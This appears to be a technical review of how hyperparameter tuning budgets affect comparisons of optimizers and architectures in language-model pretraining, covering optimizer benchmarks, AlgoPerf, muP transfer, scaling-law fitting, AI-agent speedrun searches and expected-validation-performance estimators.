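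In their runs with the 130-million-parameter model, for example, AdamW reached losses of 3.529, 3.409, 3.322 and 3.262 at training lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla optimum. The curve with α = 0.412, B = 0.5 and β = 3.117 passes within about 0.001 of all four. Muon reached 3.464 at length 1, and to match that AdamW would need (0.412/0.347)², or 1.41, times as much text. At length 8, Muon reached 3.240, which AdamW would match at a length of about 11.2, again a speedup of 1.4. The loss gap, however, shrank from 0.065 at length 1 to 0.022 at length 8.

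Because the curve flattens, small errors in the loss change the estimated speedup more in long runs. If Muon's loss at length 8 had been 0.004 higher or lower, the speedup would have been 1.3 or 1.5. The estimate also extends the curve beyond AdamW's longest run in the fit. Wen and colleagues later trained AdamW to length 16, where it reached a loss of 3.207. The curve predicts 3.220, so AdamW improves faster than the fit implies, and interpolating between its runs at 8 and 16 gives a speedup of about 1.3 instead of 1.4.

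### What remained after fair tuning

Wen and colleagues list ten papers on new optimizers. Eight claimed a 2x speedup over AdamW, DION claimed 3x and Soap claimed 1.4x. Among the optimizers Wen and colleagues tested, the highest speedup was about 1.4x on the smallest model and roughly 1.3x on larger models up to about half a billion parameters. It was smaller still at 1.2 billion parameters. The table gives validation losses for the 520-million-parameter model at the shortest and longest training lengths.

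| Optimizer | 10 billion tokens | 85 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.110 | 2.913 |
| Lion | 3.108 | 2.915 |
| Mars | 3.101 | 2.906 |
| NAdamW | 3.100 | 2.907 |
| Kron | 3.084 | 2.900 |
| Soap | 3.079 | 2.899 |
| Muon | 3.073 | 2.900 |

The bottom three are matrix-based optimizers, which multiply the gradient by matrices instead of scaling each parameter's step separately. They beat AdamW at both lengths by several times the noise. Mars and NAdamW beat it by less, and Lion matches it.

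Wen and colleagues also conclude that Soap and Kron overtake Muon when training runs long, but the losses hardly support this. At 85 billion tokens the three differ by 0.001, less than the 0.003 that the protocol requires for a real improvement. In two later runs at 16 times the Chinchilla optimum, Soap beat Muon by 0.001 on both the 130-million-parameter and the 300-million-parameter model. Muon's early lead does disappear, however.

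### A careful search on badly shuffled text

Sophia is a good example of a fair search that still produced a wrong baseline. Its developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but on incompletely shuffled text, so the text each machine received was correlated. This makes training less stable, and an unstable run can't use a high learning rate, so they settled on a rate below 0.0006. Their dataset was also of lower quality than those used today, which may have contributed.

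When Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with full shuffling, AdamW did best on the smallest model at a learning rate of 0.008, more than ten times the earlier rate. Sophia did worse than AdamW on small models with little data and slightly better when either the model or the dataset was larger, but it gave no significant speedup below half a billion parameters. Three of the four researchers who ran this re-evaluation had also worked on Sophia.

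More trials in the old code would not have helped, because the low learning rate was the best one for that code. A fair budget makes methods comparable within one training setup, but it does not correct that setup's faults.

### Two careful studies that disagree

Semenov and colleagues, who disagree with Wen and colleagues about Muon, also tuned carefully. They compared eleven optimizers on models with 124 to 720 million parameters, training about 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. They tuned each optimizer on runs of about Chinchilla-optimal length, then mostly kept those settings for longer runs. On their largest model, AdEMAMix came first and Mars second, well ahead of the rest, including Muon.

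Wen and colleagues did not include AdEMAMix among the eleven optimizers they tested, so their results conflict with the other study's only on the order of Mars and Muon. They attribute this difference mainly to the other study's smaller batches, which should favour Mars.

Semenov and colleagues' own results fit this explanation badly, because Mars rose in the ranking as batches grew, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Mars did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens, improved greatly at 131,000, and came second at 262,000. It also came second on the 720-million-parameter model with batches of a million tokens, which are larger than the smallest batches Wen and colleagues used.

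The search over learning rates is a better candidate. On the 124-million-parameter model, Semenov and colleagues tried five rates between 0.0001 and 0.002. Soap and the better of two Muon versions did best at 0.002, the highest rate tried, so their best rates may be higher still. Mars did about equally well at every rate, so the 0.002 limit doesn't hurt it, but the limit may hold back the matrix-based optimizers. At 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues mostly found the best rates between 0.004 and 0.008. They also say that Semenov and colleagues reused rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models without tuning them for every optimizer. Training Muon above 0.002 in the Semenov setup would test whether the limit held it back.

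The two studies also differ in training text, tokenizer and sequence length (512 tokens against 4,096), any of which could affect the results. In *OmniOpt*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a third benchmark on language models from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and found that rankings change with model size and input length. A careful search protects a comparison against favouritism, but it doesn't show whether the result will hold for other data and hardware.

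### AlgoPerf's rules

When researchers design their own budgets, readers have to trust each design. AlgoPerf avoids this by applying the same rules to every entrant. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes how the version with outside tuning works.

1. An entrant submits the training algorithm and a search space, or a list of five configurations. These must be the same for every task.
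2. The organisers draw five configurations from the space with a quasirandom method, which spreads them more evenly than pure chance.
3. They train all five on fixed hardware until each run reaches the task's target or hits the time limit, and keep the fastest time.
4. They repeat the whole procedure five times with new seeds and take the median.

The self-tuning track allows no tuning trials outside the timed run. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), the benchmark's original description, explains that an entrant may build any search into the algorithm, but the search counts toward the measured training time. The time limit was three times the normal one in the first competition and is now one and a half times.

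These rules deal with inherited tuning indirectly. Entrants may tune privately without limit beforehand, but they must use one search space for tasks as different as translation, speech recognition and reading medical scans. In the first competition, entrants also had to succeed on hidden variants of most tasks, with changed activation functions or normalization layers, so settings that fit one task too closely were of little use.

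Of the eighteen entries, Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, did best with outside tuning, training about 28 per cent faster than a NAdamW baseline. In the self-tuning version, only Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no learning-rate schedule, beat the baseline, by about 8 per cent. On one image-recognition task, the baseline and Distributed Shampoo both reached the target in at least one of their five repeats, but only one entry reached it reliably. With a single repeat, which of them got credit would have depended on luck.

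Enforcing the rules takes a lot of compute. Each entry with outside tuning required 350 runs, and scoring the whole competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each.

The 2026 results cover 13 self-tuning entries and add a ninth task, language modelling. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching the target on six of the nine tasks, just ahead of the entry that was effectively AdamW. Muon came sixth, but it would have come first if the targets had been 12 per cent easier, because it narrowly missed them on many tasks. The overall ranking is also a poor guide to performance on pretraining alone. The AdEMAMix entry placed twelfth overall but reached the language-modelling target in 27 per cent of the time limit, compared with 38 per cent for the baseline.

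### Giving the baseline the larger search

A comparison can also be fair if the baseline gets the larger search, because unequal tuning then can't explain a win by the new method. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) designed roughly this kind of comparison at Apple in *Mix, Don't Tune*. They wanted good Arabic models from only 200 million tokens of Arabic text, which a model has to reread many times. Two remedies for this repetition are stronger regularization, such as a high weight decay, and mixing in English text.

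Jeha and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters. For the Arabic-only baseline, they searched 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay at every size, with weight decays up to 30 times the usual value. For the mixed-language models, they carried over settings from the smallest model and varied only the mixing ratio, over seven values. The study took about 1,000 runs. The table shows how much each remedy lowered the Arabic validation loss, compared with an Arabic-only model on the carried-over settings.

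| Model size | Tuning the Arabic-only model | Mixing in English |
|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 600 million | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| 1.43 billion | 3.1% | 12.9% |

Tuning the mixed-language models' hyperparameters as well improved their loss by less than 1 per cent at every size. A mixed-language model with 600 million parameters also beat the tuned Arabic-only model with 1.43 billion.

Compute was less evenly matched than the number of trials. An Arabic-only run used 20 billion tokens at every model size, while the mixed-language runs used more as the model grew, up to 97 billion tokens for the largest. Jeha and colleagues accept this because they treat Arabic text, not compute, as the scarce resource. The imbalance doesn't undermine the result at 380 million parameters, where the mixed-language runs used only 12 billion tokens and still performed clearly better. The baseline's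 search also covered only two settings, so another form of regularization might have closed some of the gap, though probably not all 10 percentage points.

### Searches run by AI agents

AI agents can now run very large searches on small models. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes two weeks in which OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) competed on a track of the nanoGPT speedrun. The track fixes the model and the data, and entrants change only the optimizer, its schedules, the initialization and related settings to reach a target loss in the fewest steps. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At about $2.50 an hour, the price implied by Allen-Zhu's estimates, the search cost some $35,000, about a third of the cost of training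 one 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

A gain of 2 per cent after 10,000 runs is hard to credit to any one idea. The agents combined human entries and tuned the combinations. In a separate phase that required them to propose new ideas, they didn't beat the baseline. About 20 of the 60 steps came from a late round in which Claude removed components that were hurting the result and searched some settings again. Nobody gave the previous record's recipe a search of the same size, so the share of the gain due to tuning alone is unknown.

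Such shares are hard to recover from the speedrun's public record. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the 77 records set on the speedrun's main track between May 2024 and March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Simple and moderately difficult changes, a group that includes hyperparameter tuning and library upgrades, account for a factor of about 21. The records leave out failed attempts, and the four that credit an AI agent don't include how much computing the agents used, so nobody can work out the tuning budget behind a record.

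For small models, search is now easy enough that a laboratory no longer has the usual excuse for an under-tuned baseline. If it has an agent improve its new optimizer for two weeks, it can have the same agent improve AdamW for two weeks. But the number of trials is a worse measure of tuning effort than it used to be, because an agent chooses each run based on earlier runs and other people's published results. Ten thousand runs chosen this way are worth far more than ten thousand random draws. A fairer comparison would give each method the same agent, instructions, chip-hours and access to outside sources, and would start from the best public recipe for that method.

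Even then the effort may not be equal. Prime Intellect noticed that the agents sometimes adjusted a new optimizer's special settings without first retuning the learning rate, then dropped the optimizer. The company doubts that all of the abandoned methods deserved this. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. These habits favour established methods. The agents' training data may favour them too, as a form of inherited tuning. METR warns that the data may already contain ideas relevant to the speedrun, and there is far more published advice on AdamW than on a month-old optimizer.

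Larger searches also benefit more from luck. If all configurations were equally good, the best of 10,000 runs would score about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.9 for the best of 20. For this reason, the speedrun requires a statistical test, and one of Claude's intermediate results, at 2,950 steps, was based on 31 runs.

None of this is affordable at full scale. Ten thousand trials of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter model would cost about a billion dollars.

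## Tuning small models and carrying the result to larger ones

Ten thousand trials on a tiny model take very little compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, training data grows in proportion to model size, so the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

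Hyperparameter search on small models helps tune a large one only if the best settings stay the same as the model grows or change predictably. Using small models to compare methods also requires that the methods rank the same at the larger size. The ranking can change even if the settings transfer perfectly, because one method may gain more from scale than another.

### Rescaling the model so that its settings stay put

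A model's width is the length of the vector it keeps for each token. Under the usual initialisation, the best learning rate η falls as the width grows. In a layer of width d, each output is a sum of d terms, each a weight times an input. The starting weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√d, so the terms partly cancel and the sum is about equally large at any width. AdamW then moves each weight by about η in whichever direction lowers the loss. These changes mostly add up, shifting the output by about dη. Doubling the width therefore doubles the effect of a step, so a good learning rate for the small model is too high for the large one.

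Maximal update parametrization, or muP, which Greg Yang and others introduced in 2021, removes this effect. The name refers to the largest updates that don't blow up as the width increases. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the rules for Adam-type optimizers:

- Hidden weights start with a variance proportional to 1/d, as in the standard setup.
- Output weights start with a variance proportional to 1/d², where the standard setup has 1/d.
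- The learning rate is η/d, where the standard setup has η.

The researcher searches for η on a narrow model, and the same η should then be best for a wide one. (Practical versions treat the embedding layer separately.)

Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, used muP to compare AdamW, Lion and Sophia. They first trained models of five widths, from 128 to 2,048, and found that the best learning rate for Lion and Sophia was the same at every width, although Lion's loss was very sensitive to small changes in the learning rate. They then searched a grid of 365 configurations on a 50-million-parameter model for each optimizer and architecture, and used the best configurations for models with 2.7 billion parameters. The larger models are ten times as wide (2,560 versus 256), so muP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by ten. Sophia reached the lowest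 loss, Lion used the fewest GPU-hours, and AdamW scored best on benchmarks.

Both models had 32 layers, so the main change in shape was the width, which muP covers. But the large runs also used batches four times as big and 60 times as much text, and muP's width rules don't adjust for either. The settings for each optimizer may therefore have been slightly off at full size, and by different amounts.

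The evidence for transfer across width is good. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that researchers have checked it on Transformers of up to 6.7 billion parameters and studied it up to 10 billion. However, *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that existing proofs cover only restricted cases such as linear networks.

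Transfer is less certain when something other than width changes. Researchers disagree about whether learning rates carry over to deeper models, and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found no transfer in one architecture, nGPT, until its parameters were rescaled in a new way. Transfer to longer training is also less certain. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent work in which muP helps mainly early in training unless weight decay is adjusted too. Poor transfer affects a comparison in the same way as poor tuning. If the baseline's settings transfer well and the new method's don't, the new method will fall further short of its best performance at full size, even though both had the same search.

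### Fitting a formula for the best setting

The alternative is to find the best settings at several sizes and fit a curve through them. Wen and colleagues used the twelve searches they had run for each optimizer. For every setting whose best value moved, they fitted

h(N, D) = α N^(−A) D^(−B) + β

where h is the best value, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit supplies α, A, B and β. If A is 0.5 and β is zero, for example, a model with four times as many parameters needs half the value.

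They tested the formula on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, more than twice as large as any used to fit it, trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. The formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found in a full search for AdamW.

That is a good result for AdamW, but they tested only that optimizer, at one training length. They relied on the formula for other optimizers and for runs up to eight times as long, where an error of 0.003 matters more. On their 520-million-parameter model at eight times the Chinchilla optimum, a 1.1-fold speedup corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.005.

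A fitted formula can cover any hyperparameter, including weight decay and warmup, and it accounts for the length of training. But it needs a separate set of searches for each optimizer, whereas muP needs one search and some code changes.

### How many trials each size needs

Small models are cheap to train but hard to tune. Lourie and colleagues trained a Llama-style Transformer with AdamW at seven sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters, using 32 tokens per parameter. Each trial drew seven settings at random, among them the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and warmup. They then tried to fit a scaling law, a formula for the best achievable loss:

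L(N, D) = E + a N^(−b) + c D^(−g)

E is the part of the loss that remains at any scale, and the other letters are constants. The law was fitted to the four smallest sizes, and its predictions were tested on the larger ones.

With 4 hyperparameter configurations per model size, no scaling law was visible, because the best of the four was often poor and the losses were erratic. With 16, there was still no reliable fit. With 64, the law was clearly visible but predicted larger models badly, and with 256 it was accurate. Other choices mattered less. For example, all six ways of counting a model's parameters gave reasonable laws.

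This is because good configurations are rarer at small sizes. In the table, a configuration is near the best if its loss is within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest loss. The third row follows from the second.

| | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Runs for the price of one billion-parameter run | 65,536 | 64 |
| Share of random configurations near the best | 7.9% | 28.1% |
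| Trials for a 95% chance of at least one near the best | 37 | 10 |
| Trials in the main experiment | 867 | 128 |

The 37 and 10 are minimums. At about four and a half characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is a difference of roughly 0.3 in the loss per token, a hundred times the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues treat as a real difference. Comparing methods that differ by one per cent requires a much finer search.

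Lourie and colleagues also give a formula for how the remaining shortfall depends on the number of trials. Near the best configuration, the loss rises steeply in only a few directions of the search space, and moving in the others hardly matters. If k is the number of directions that matter and M trials land in this neighbourhood, the best of them misses the best possible loss by about

gap ≈ C M^(−2/k)

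where C depends mainly on how much the loss varies within the neighbourhood. With k = 2, doubling the trials halves the gap. With k = 1, it cuts the gap to a quarter. Their example starts from 100 trials at k = 2. The same quality takes about 14 trials at k = 1 and 858 at k = 3. In their experiments k was about 2 for the smallest models and fell to 1 as the models grew.

The formula counts only the trials that land in the neighbourhood, which in the final fits were the best 8 per cent at 4 million parameters and the best 50 per cent at 134 million. So 100 useful trials at the small size take about 1,250 random draws, while 14 at the larger size take 28. All the small runs together still use little more compute than a single run at 134 million parameters. These numbers apply to a blind search over very wide ranges, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and a developer who starts from a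 sensible recipe needs fewer trials. The formula also leaves out seed noise.

A researcher should therefore run hundreds of trials on the smallest models and a few dozen on the next ones up. Most of the compute should still go to the largest size. If the law is fitted to four evenly spaced sizes and the target is one step beyond them, an error at the largest size shifts the prediction by its full amount, while an error at the smallest shifts it by half.

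Even a well-fitted law is unreliable far from its data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed near the measured sizes but diverged beyond them because the estimates of E varied widely. This affected their comparison of Transformers with normalisation layers before each sublayer (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They gave post-norm, which is harder to tune, about four times as many trials as pre-norm at the two smaller sizes. Pre-norm scaled better over the measured range. In extrapolation, post-norm eventually overtook it if each architecture had its own E, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they shared one.

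### Gains that shrink

HybridNorm trained well at 1.2 billion parameters but became unstable at 3 billion, an obvious failure to transfer. A gain that shrinks as the model grows is harder to notice.

Wen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.3 to 1.4 times for Muon, Soap and NAdamW on smaller models. At 1.2 billion parameters, all three speedups shrank to about 1.1 times, and Muon and Soap no longer had a significant lead over NAdamW.

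The gain also didn't appear in the benchmark scores. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15 on ten tests, Muon 66.98 and NAdamW 66.70. These gaps are about as large as the seed noise in the Tencent experiments at a similar model size, so they don't show that Muon is worse. A speedup of 1.1 lowers the loss so little that ten benchmarks probably wouldn't be enough to detect it.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found no such decline. It used muP and scaled weight decay in proportion to 1/width. Muon, Soap and Shampoo then kept a speedup of about 1.4x over a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

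The treatment of weight decay may explain part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues' formula adjusted AdamW's weight decay for model size but kept Muon's fixed. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model is three times as wide as their smallest one, so the 1/width rule would have cut Muon's weight decay to a third. They also ran a full search at this size only for AdamW. Muon's learning rate is a less likely cause. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that Muon's best learning rate changes with width, but the loss is so flat around it that a rate tuned on a small model remains nearly optimal.

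If a new method's gain shrinks as models get larger, researchers should retune the method at the largest size the compute budget allows before concluding that scale removed the gain.

### Rankings that flip before the learning rate falls

Shortening a run can also mislead, even when the model is full-sized. In the runs of Wen and colleagues, the loss curves crossed as the learning rate fell, and early in training they exaggerated the differences between optimizers. Changing only the weight decay could make the loss drop faster at first but level off at a worse value.

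The likely cause is that a high learning rate keeps the parameters bouncing around a good solution, which holds the loss above what the model could reach. Lowering the rate removes this excess loss. The excess can differ between two methods, so the one that is behind at the halfway point may gain more from the final decay.

Lourie and colleagues found that fitting a scaling law to runs with a fully decayed learning rate reduced its error on the held-out model size by 98 per cent. To get finished runs of several lengths with less compute, they trained each configuration once at a constant rate, saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints, and continued training from each one for 25 per cent more steps while lowering the rate to nearly zero. This produces eight finished runs for about 2.1 times the compute of the constant-rate run, compared with 5.6 times for training all eight separately.

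### Best settings that change with size

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied how many times to repeat a small, valuable collection of text in pretraining. Their collection had 100 million tokens. Its repetitions made up 80 per cent of each training run and ordinary web text made up the rest, so more repetitions meant a longer run.

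On a collection of mathematical text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 repetitions of the text than with 8. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.104 higher with 16 repetitions than with 8, and at 520 million it was 0.524 higher. Wang and Kanamori repeated the comparison with six new seeds and got a difference of 0.509. The loss was lower with 8 repetitions for all twelve seeds. Using the 50-million-parameter model's setting at 520 million would have produced a much worse model and used twice as many tokens.

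Here a wrong setting hurt larger models more, whereas Lourie and colleagues found that larger models are easier to tune. The two results are compatible because Lourie and colleagues trained on fresh text. Larger models memorise repeated text more easily, so too much repetition hurts them more.

Predicting the single best count for the larger model didn't always work either. A simple formula fitted to smaller models gave 4 repetitions for the 520-million-parameter model instead of 8. Wang and Kanamori had more success with a shortlist:

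1. Train models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters with each of seven repetition counts.
2. For each count, measure how far its loss lies above the best count at that size, and fit a straight line to this excess against the logarithm of the model size.
3. Extend the lines to the target size and keep the three counts with the lowest predicted excess.
4. Train the large model with those three and pick the winner.

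On collections of medical and legal text, the shortlist contained the best of the seven counts at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. Keeping the three best counts from the 80-million-parameter model gave losses 0.21 and 0.66 higher at 520 million. The procedure would take about a third as much compute as training all seven counts at full size. It should also work for learning rates or weight decay, where training a few candidates at the target size protects against a small error in muP or in a fitted formula.

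### Differences that only large runs reveal

A small experiment can also miss a real improvement. Allen-Zhu studied Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the vectors of the three previous tokens. They increase a Transformer's parameters by at most 0.15 per cent. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, their gain was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds.

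In later runs with 1 to 2 trillion tokens and models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, Canon layers clearly raised the average of 13 benchmarks, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Models with Canon layers also needed less text to match the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The saving was 25 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters, 32 per cent at 3 billion and about 28 per cent at 8 billion, so it showed no sign of shrinking as the models grew. The later runs also used a better text collection, and Allen-Zhu can't say whether the extra tokens or the better text made the gain clear.

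The retuned ordinary 8-billion-parameter Transformer beat Nvidia's baseline by an average of 2.5 points on ten benchmarks. Adding Canon layers raised its average from 62.6 to about 63.6, so the gap between the two baselines was about two and a half times the gain from Canon layers. Some of that gap could come from differences in testing, because Allen-Zhu had to use Nvidia's published scores.

Allen-Zhu trained each Transformer at two learning rates instead of repeating seeds, at about $100,000 a run. At 8 billion parameters, the rates were 0.002 and 0.003, with weight decays of 0.03 and 0.02, so weight decay shrank the parameters equally fast in both runs. Using two rates protects the baseline against a badly chosen one and shows whether the conclusion holds in both runs.

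The drawback of this design is that it gives no estimate of the noise, because the two runs also differ in learning rate. The evidence for Canon layers is still strong. In each of four combinations of model size and training length, both runs with Canon layers beat both runs without them. If the layers made no difference and the runs were independent, the probability of this would be 1/6 in any one combination and about 1 in 1,300 in all four.

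The summary tables are harder to interpret because they take the better score on each benchmark, so one row can combine results from two different models. Luck raises the reported average more this way than when one run is chosen by its average. If each benchmark score has one point of noise, taking the better of two runs on every benchmark adds about 0.56 points to the average, while choosing the run with the better average adds only about 0.16, because the luck on different benchmarks partly cancels.

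For Canon layers the extra luck is about equal on both sides. It is less equal in the comparison with linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. At 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, the linear models were tried at three learning rates and the Transformers at two, which on the same assumption would give the linear models an advantage of about 0.3 points. Mamba2, a linear model, beat the ordinary Transformer by 0.4 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1 at 3 billion, so those leads may be luck. Allen-Zhu publishes the scores of every run, so readers can check such cases.

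Some differences between models stayed hidden even at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, because no model could reliably combine two stated facts to answer a question without writing out intermediate steps. Allen-Zhu had predicted the gain from Canon layers using models of under 100 million parameters trained on artificial tasks, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. A small experiment can therefore be informative if it tests the skill that the new design should improve.

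### Whether Muon keeps its advantage

Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trend of shrinking speedups to larger models. They fitted scaling laws to the losses of 16 runs with AdamW and Muon, and predicted that Muon's loss would be slightly higher than AdamW's at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data.

Developers have since moved towards Muon. Moonshot used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) scales Muon and SOAP to dense models of 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) of up to 72 billion.

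Kimi K2 shows that Muon works at very large scale, but a fair test of whether it beats AdamW there would need a second Kimi K2 trained with a tuned AdamW. Moonshot's claim of a twofold speedup is doubtful because it relied partly on intermediate checkpoints and a weak AdamW baseline.

The forecast also has weaknesses. It extends a trend to a model about six times as large as any in the data, and Lourie and colleagues found that small errors in E decide the outcome of such extrapolations. Muon was still ahead at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size in the data, even though its settings had not been searched as fully as AdamW's. The study that lowered weight decay with width found a steady speedup of 1.4 at about the same size. Muon therefore probably keeps some advantage at 7 billion parameters, though perhaps much less than the twofold speedup that Moonshot reported.

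A direct test would be affordable. At the Chinchilla optimum, a 7-billion-parameter model is trained on about 140 billion tokens. By Allen-Zhu's figures, one run takes about 5,000 hours on an H200 chip and costs around $13,000. Testing four learning rates for each optimizer would cost about $100,000, as much as one of Allen-Zhu's largest runs.

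## Reporting a gain together with its tuning budget

Scores of 66 for a new model and 63.7 for its baseline could come from five tuning trials each, or from 500 trials for one and a single trial for the other. Most papers report only the best score, so readers can't tell these cases apart or know what score they would get if they could run only ten trials.

Dodge and colleagues tried to recover the missing tuning budgets for some published results. They ran random searches with the same models and estimated the average number of trials needed to match each published score. On SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the simplest baseline needed 2 trials and the newly proposed model needed 20. With larger budgets, every model scored well above its published result, and the ranking depended on the budget. BiDAF, a question-answering model, needed 55 trials, or about 18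 days on one GPU. Neither the SciTail paper nor the BiDAF paper had described its search. These counts are rough, because the original researchers probably tuned by hand and Dodge and colleagues had to choose the search ranges themselves.

### The expected best of n trials

Expected validation performance shows what a smaller search would probably have found. It reuses trials the researcher has already run, so it takes no extra training.

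Suppose a researcher runs B random trials and sorts the validation scores from worst to best, v₁ to v_B. Someone else can run only n trials from the same search space.

1. Treat the B observed scores as the full range of outcomes, all equally likely. One new trial then scores v_i or lower with probability i/B.
2. The best of n trials is v_i or lower only if all n trials are. Random trials are independent, so this has probability (i/B)ⁿ.
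3. The best is exactly v_i with probability (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ.
4. Multiply each score by its probability and add up the results:

expected best of n = Σ v_i [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ ]

In an invented example, model A scores 60, 61, 62, 63 and 66 in five trials, and model B scores 62.5, 62.8, 63.1, 63.4 and 63.7. For n = 1, every score has probability 1/5, so the formula gives the plain average. For n = 5, the probabilities from the lowest score to the highest are 0.0003, 0.0099, 0.0675, 0.2499 and 0.6723, so the top score gets about two thirds of the weight.

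| Trials | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| 2 | 63.5 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 64.9 | 63.6 |

B is the better choice for a reader with one trial, but A has the higher expected score with two or more. A paper that printed only the best scores would report that A leads by 2.3 points, while A's expected lead at five trials is 1.4 points.

A model with the higher average can still lose often. A's higher average depends entirely on the trial that scored 66. If we draw two trials at random from each model's five scores, A's best beats B's only about 40 per cent of the time. With five trials each, A wins about 67 per cent of the time.

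For this reason, Lourie, Cho and He prefer the median in *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023), the value that half of all searches would match or beat. The median best of n trials is the lowest v_i for which (i/B)ⁿ is at least one half. In the example, it is 63 for A and 63.4 for B at two and three trials, and 66 for A and 63.7 for B from four trials on. A therefore overtakes B at two trials if we compare averages and at four if we compare medians.

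When one method's trials take longer than another's, the horizontal axis can show tuning time instead of the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues did this to compare three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier. With less than two hours of tuning, simple fixed word vectors (GloVe) did best. Between about six hours and a day, ELMo, a pretrained language model, did best with its parameters frozen. With ten days, ELMo did best with its parameters also trained on the task. An earlier study had concluded that freezing is better, which is true only for the middle budget.

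### Estimates from too few trials

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula tends to give scores that are too low, and they proposed an unbiased alternative. The formula allows the same trial to appear more than once among the n, so a simulated search of five trials often contains only three or four different ones. The alternative counts only sets of n different trials. At n = 5 the only such set is the whole sample, so the estimate for model A is 66, the observed best.

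Tang and colleagues showed that the bias can reverse the ranking of two models. In a simulation based on real document-classification results with 25 trials per model, the formula on average placed a simple network ahead of an LSTM at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was actually better.

In a 2021 reply, Dodge and colleagues compared three estimators: the original, the unbiased one, and a third that is more biased than the original. In simulations with 30 trials, the unbiased estimator varied most from one search to the next and the third varied least. The original had the smallest average squared error. They then ran 100 real trials for each of two text classifiers, drew smaller samples of 15 to 30 trials, and counted how often each estimator picked the worse classifier. The unbiased estimator picked it most often.

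They ran this last test at n = B, where the unbiased estimate is the best score in the sample. Most papers report that score, so the result is also evidence against the usual practice. For small samples the original formula is the better choice, as long as readers know it tends to underestimate. With 100 trials the three curves look almost the same.

A larger problem with all three estimators is that another sample of trials can give a different answer. Lourie and colleagues took two samples of 25 trials from the same document-classification data. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the simple network after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimator, but in the other it never did.

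Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, doesn't work well here because no resample can contain a score above the best one observed. Tang and colleagues found that, at a budget of 20 trials, bootstrapped 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time.

Lourie and colleagues developed confidence bands that do contain the true curve at the stated rate. Their method bounds the share of configurations that score below each level, raises those bounds to the power n, as in step 2 above, and reads off the median. They tentatively suggest three grades of evidence, whose conditions should hold over a substantial part of the curve. Evidence is weak if one model's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's estimated curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap.

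The bands need many trials. In the main example, a band at 80 per cent confidence for budgets of up to n trials needed about 6.25n trials. A band for budgets of up to five trials would therefore need about 31, and one for budgets of up to 20 would need about 125.

### Search spaces and hand tuning

The curve describes a model together with its search space. If a researcher had narrowed model A's ranges to exclude the configurations scoring 60 and 61, the other three would average 63.7, and A would beat B even with a single trial. Lourie and colleagues point out that any model is quick to tune in a small enough space. A curve reported without its search space is therefore hard to interpret, and it is weak evidence of how the model would do in a narrower or better-chosen space.

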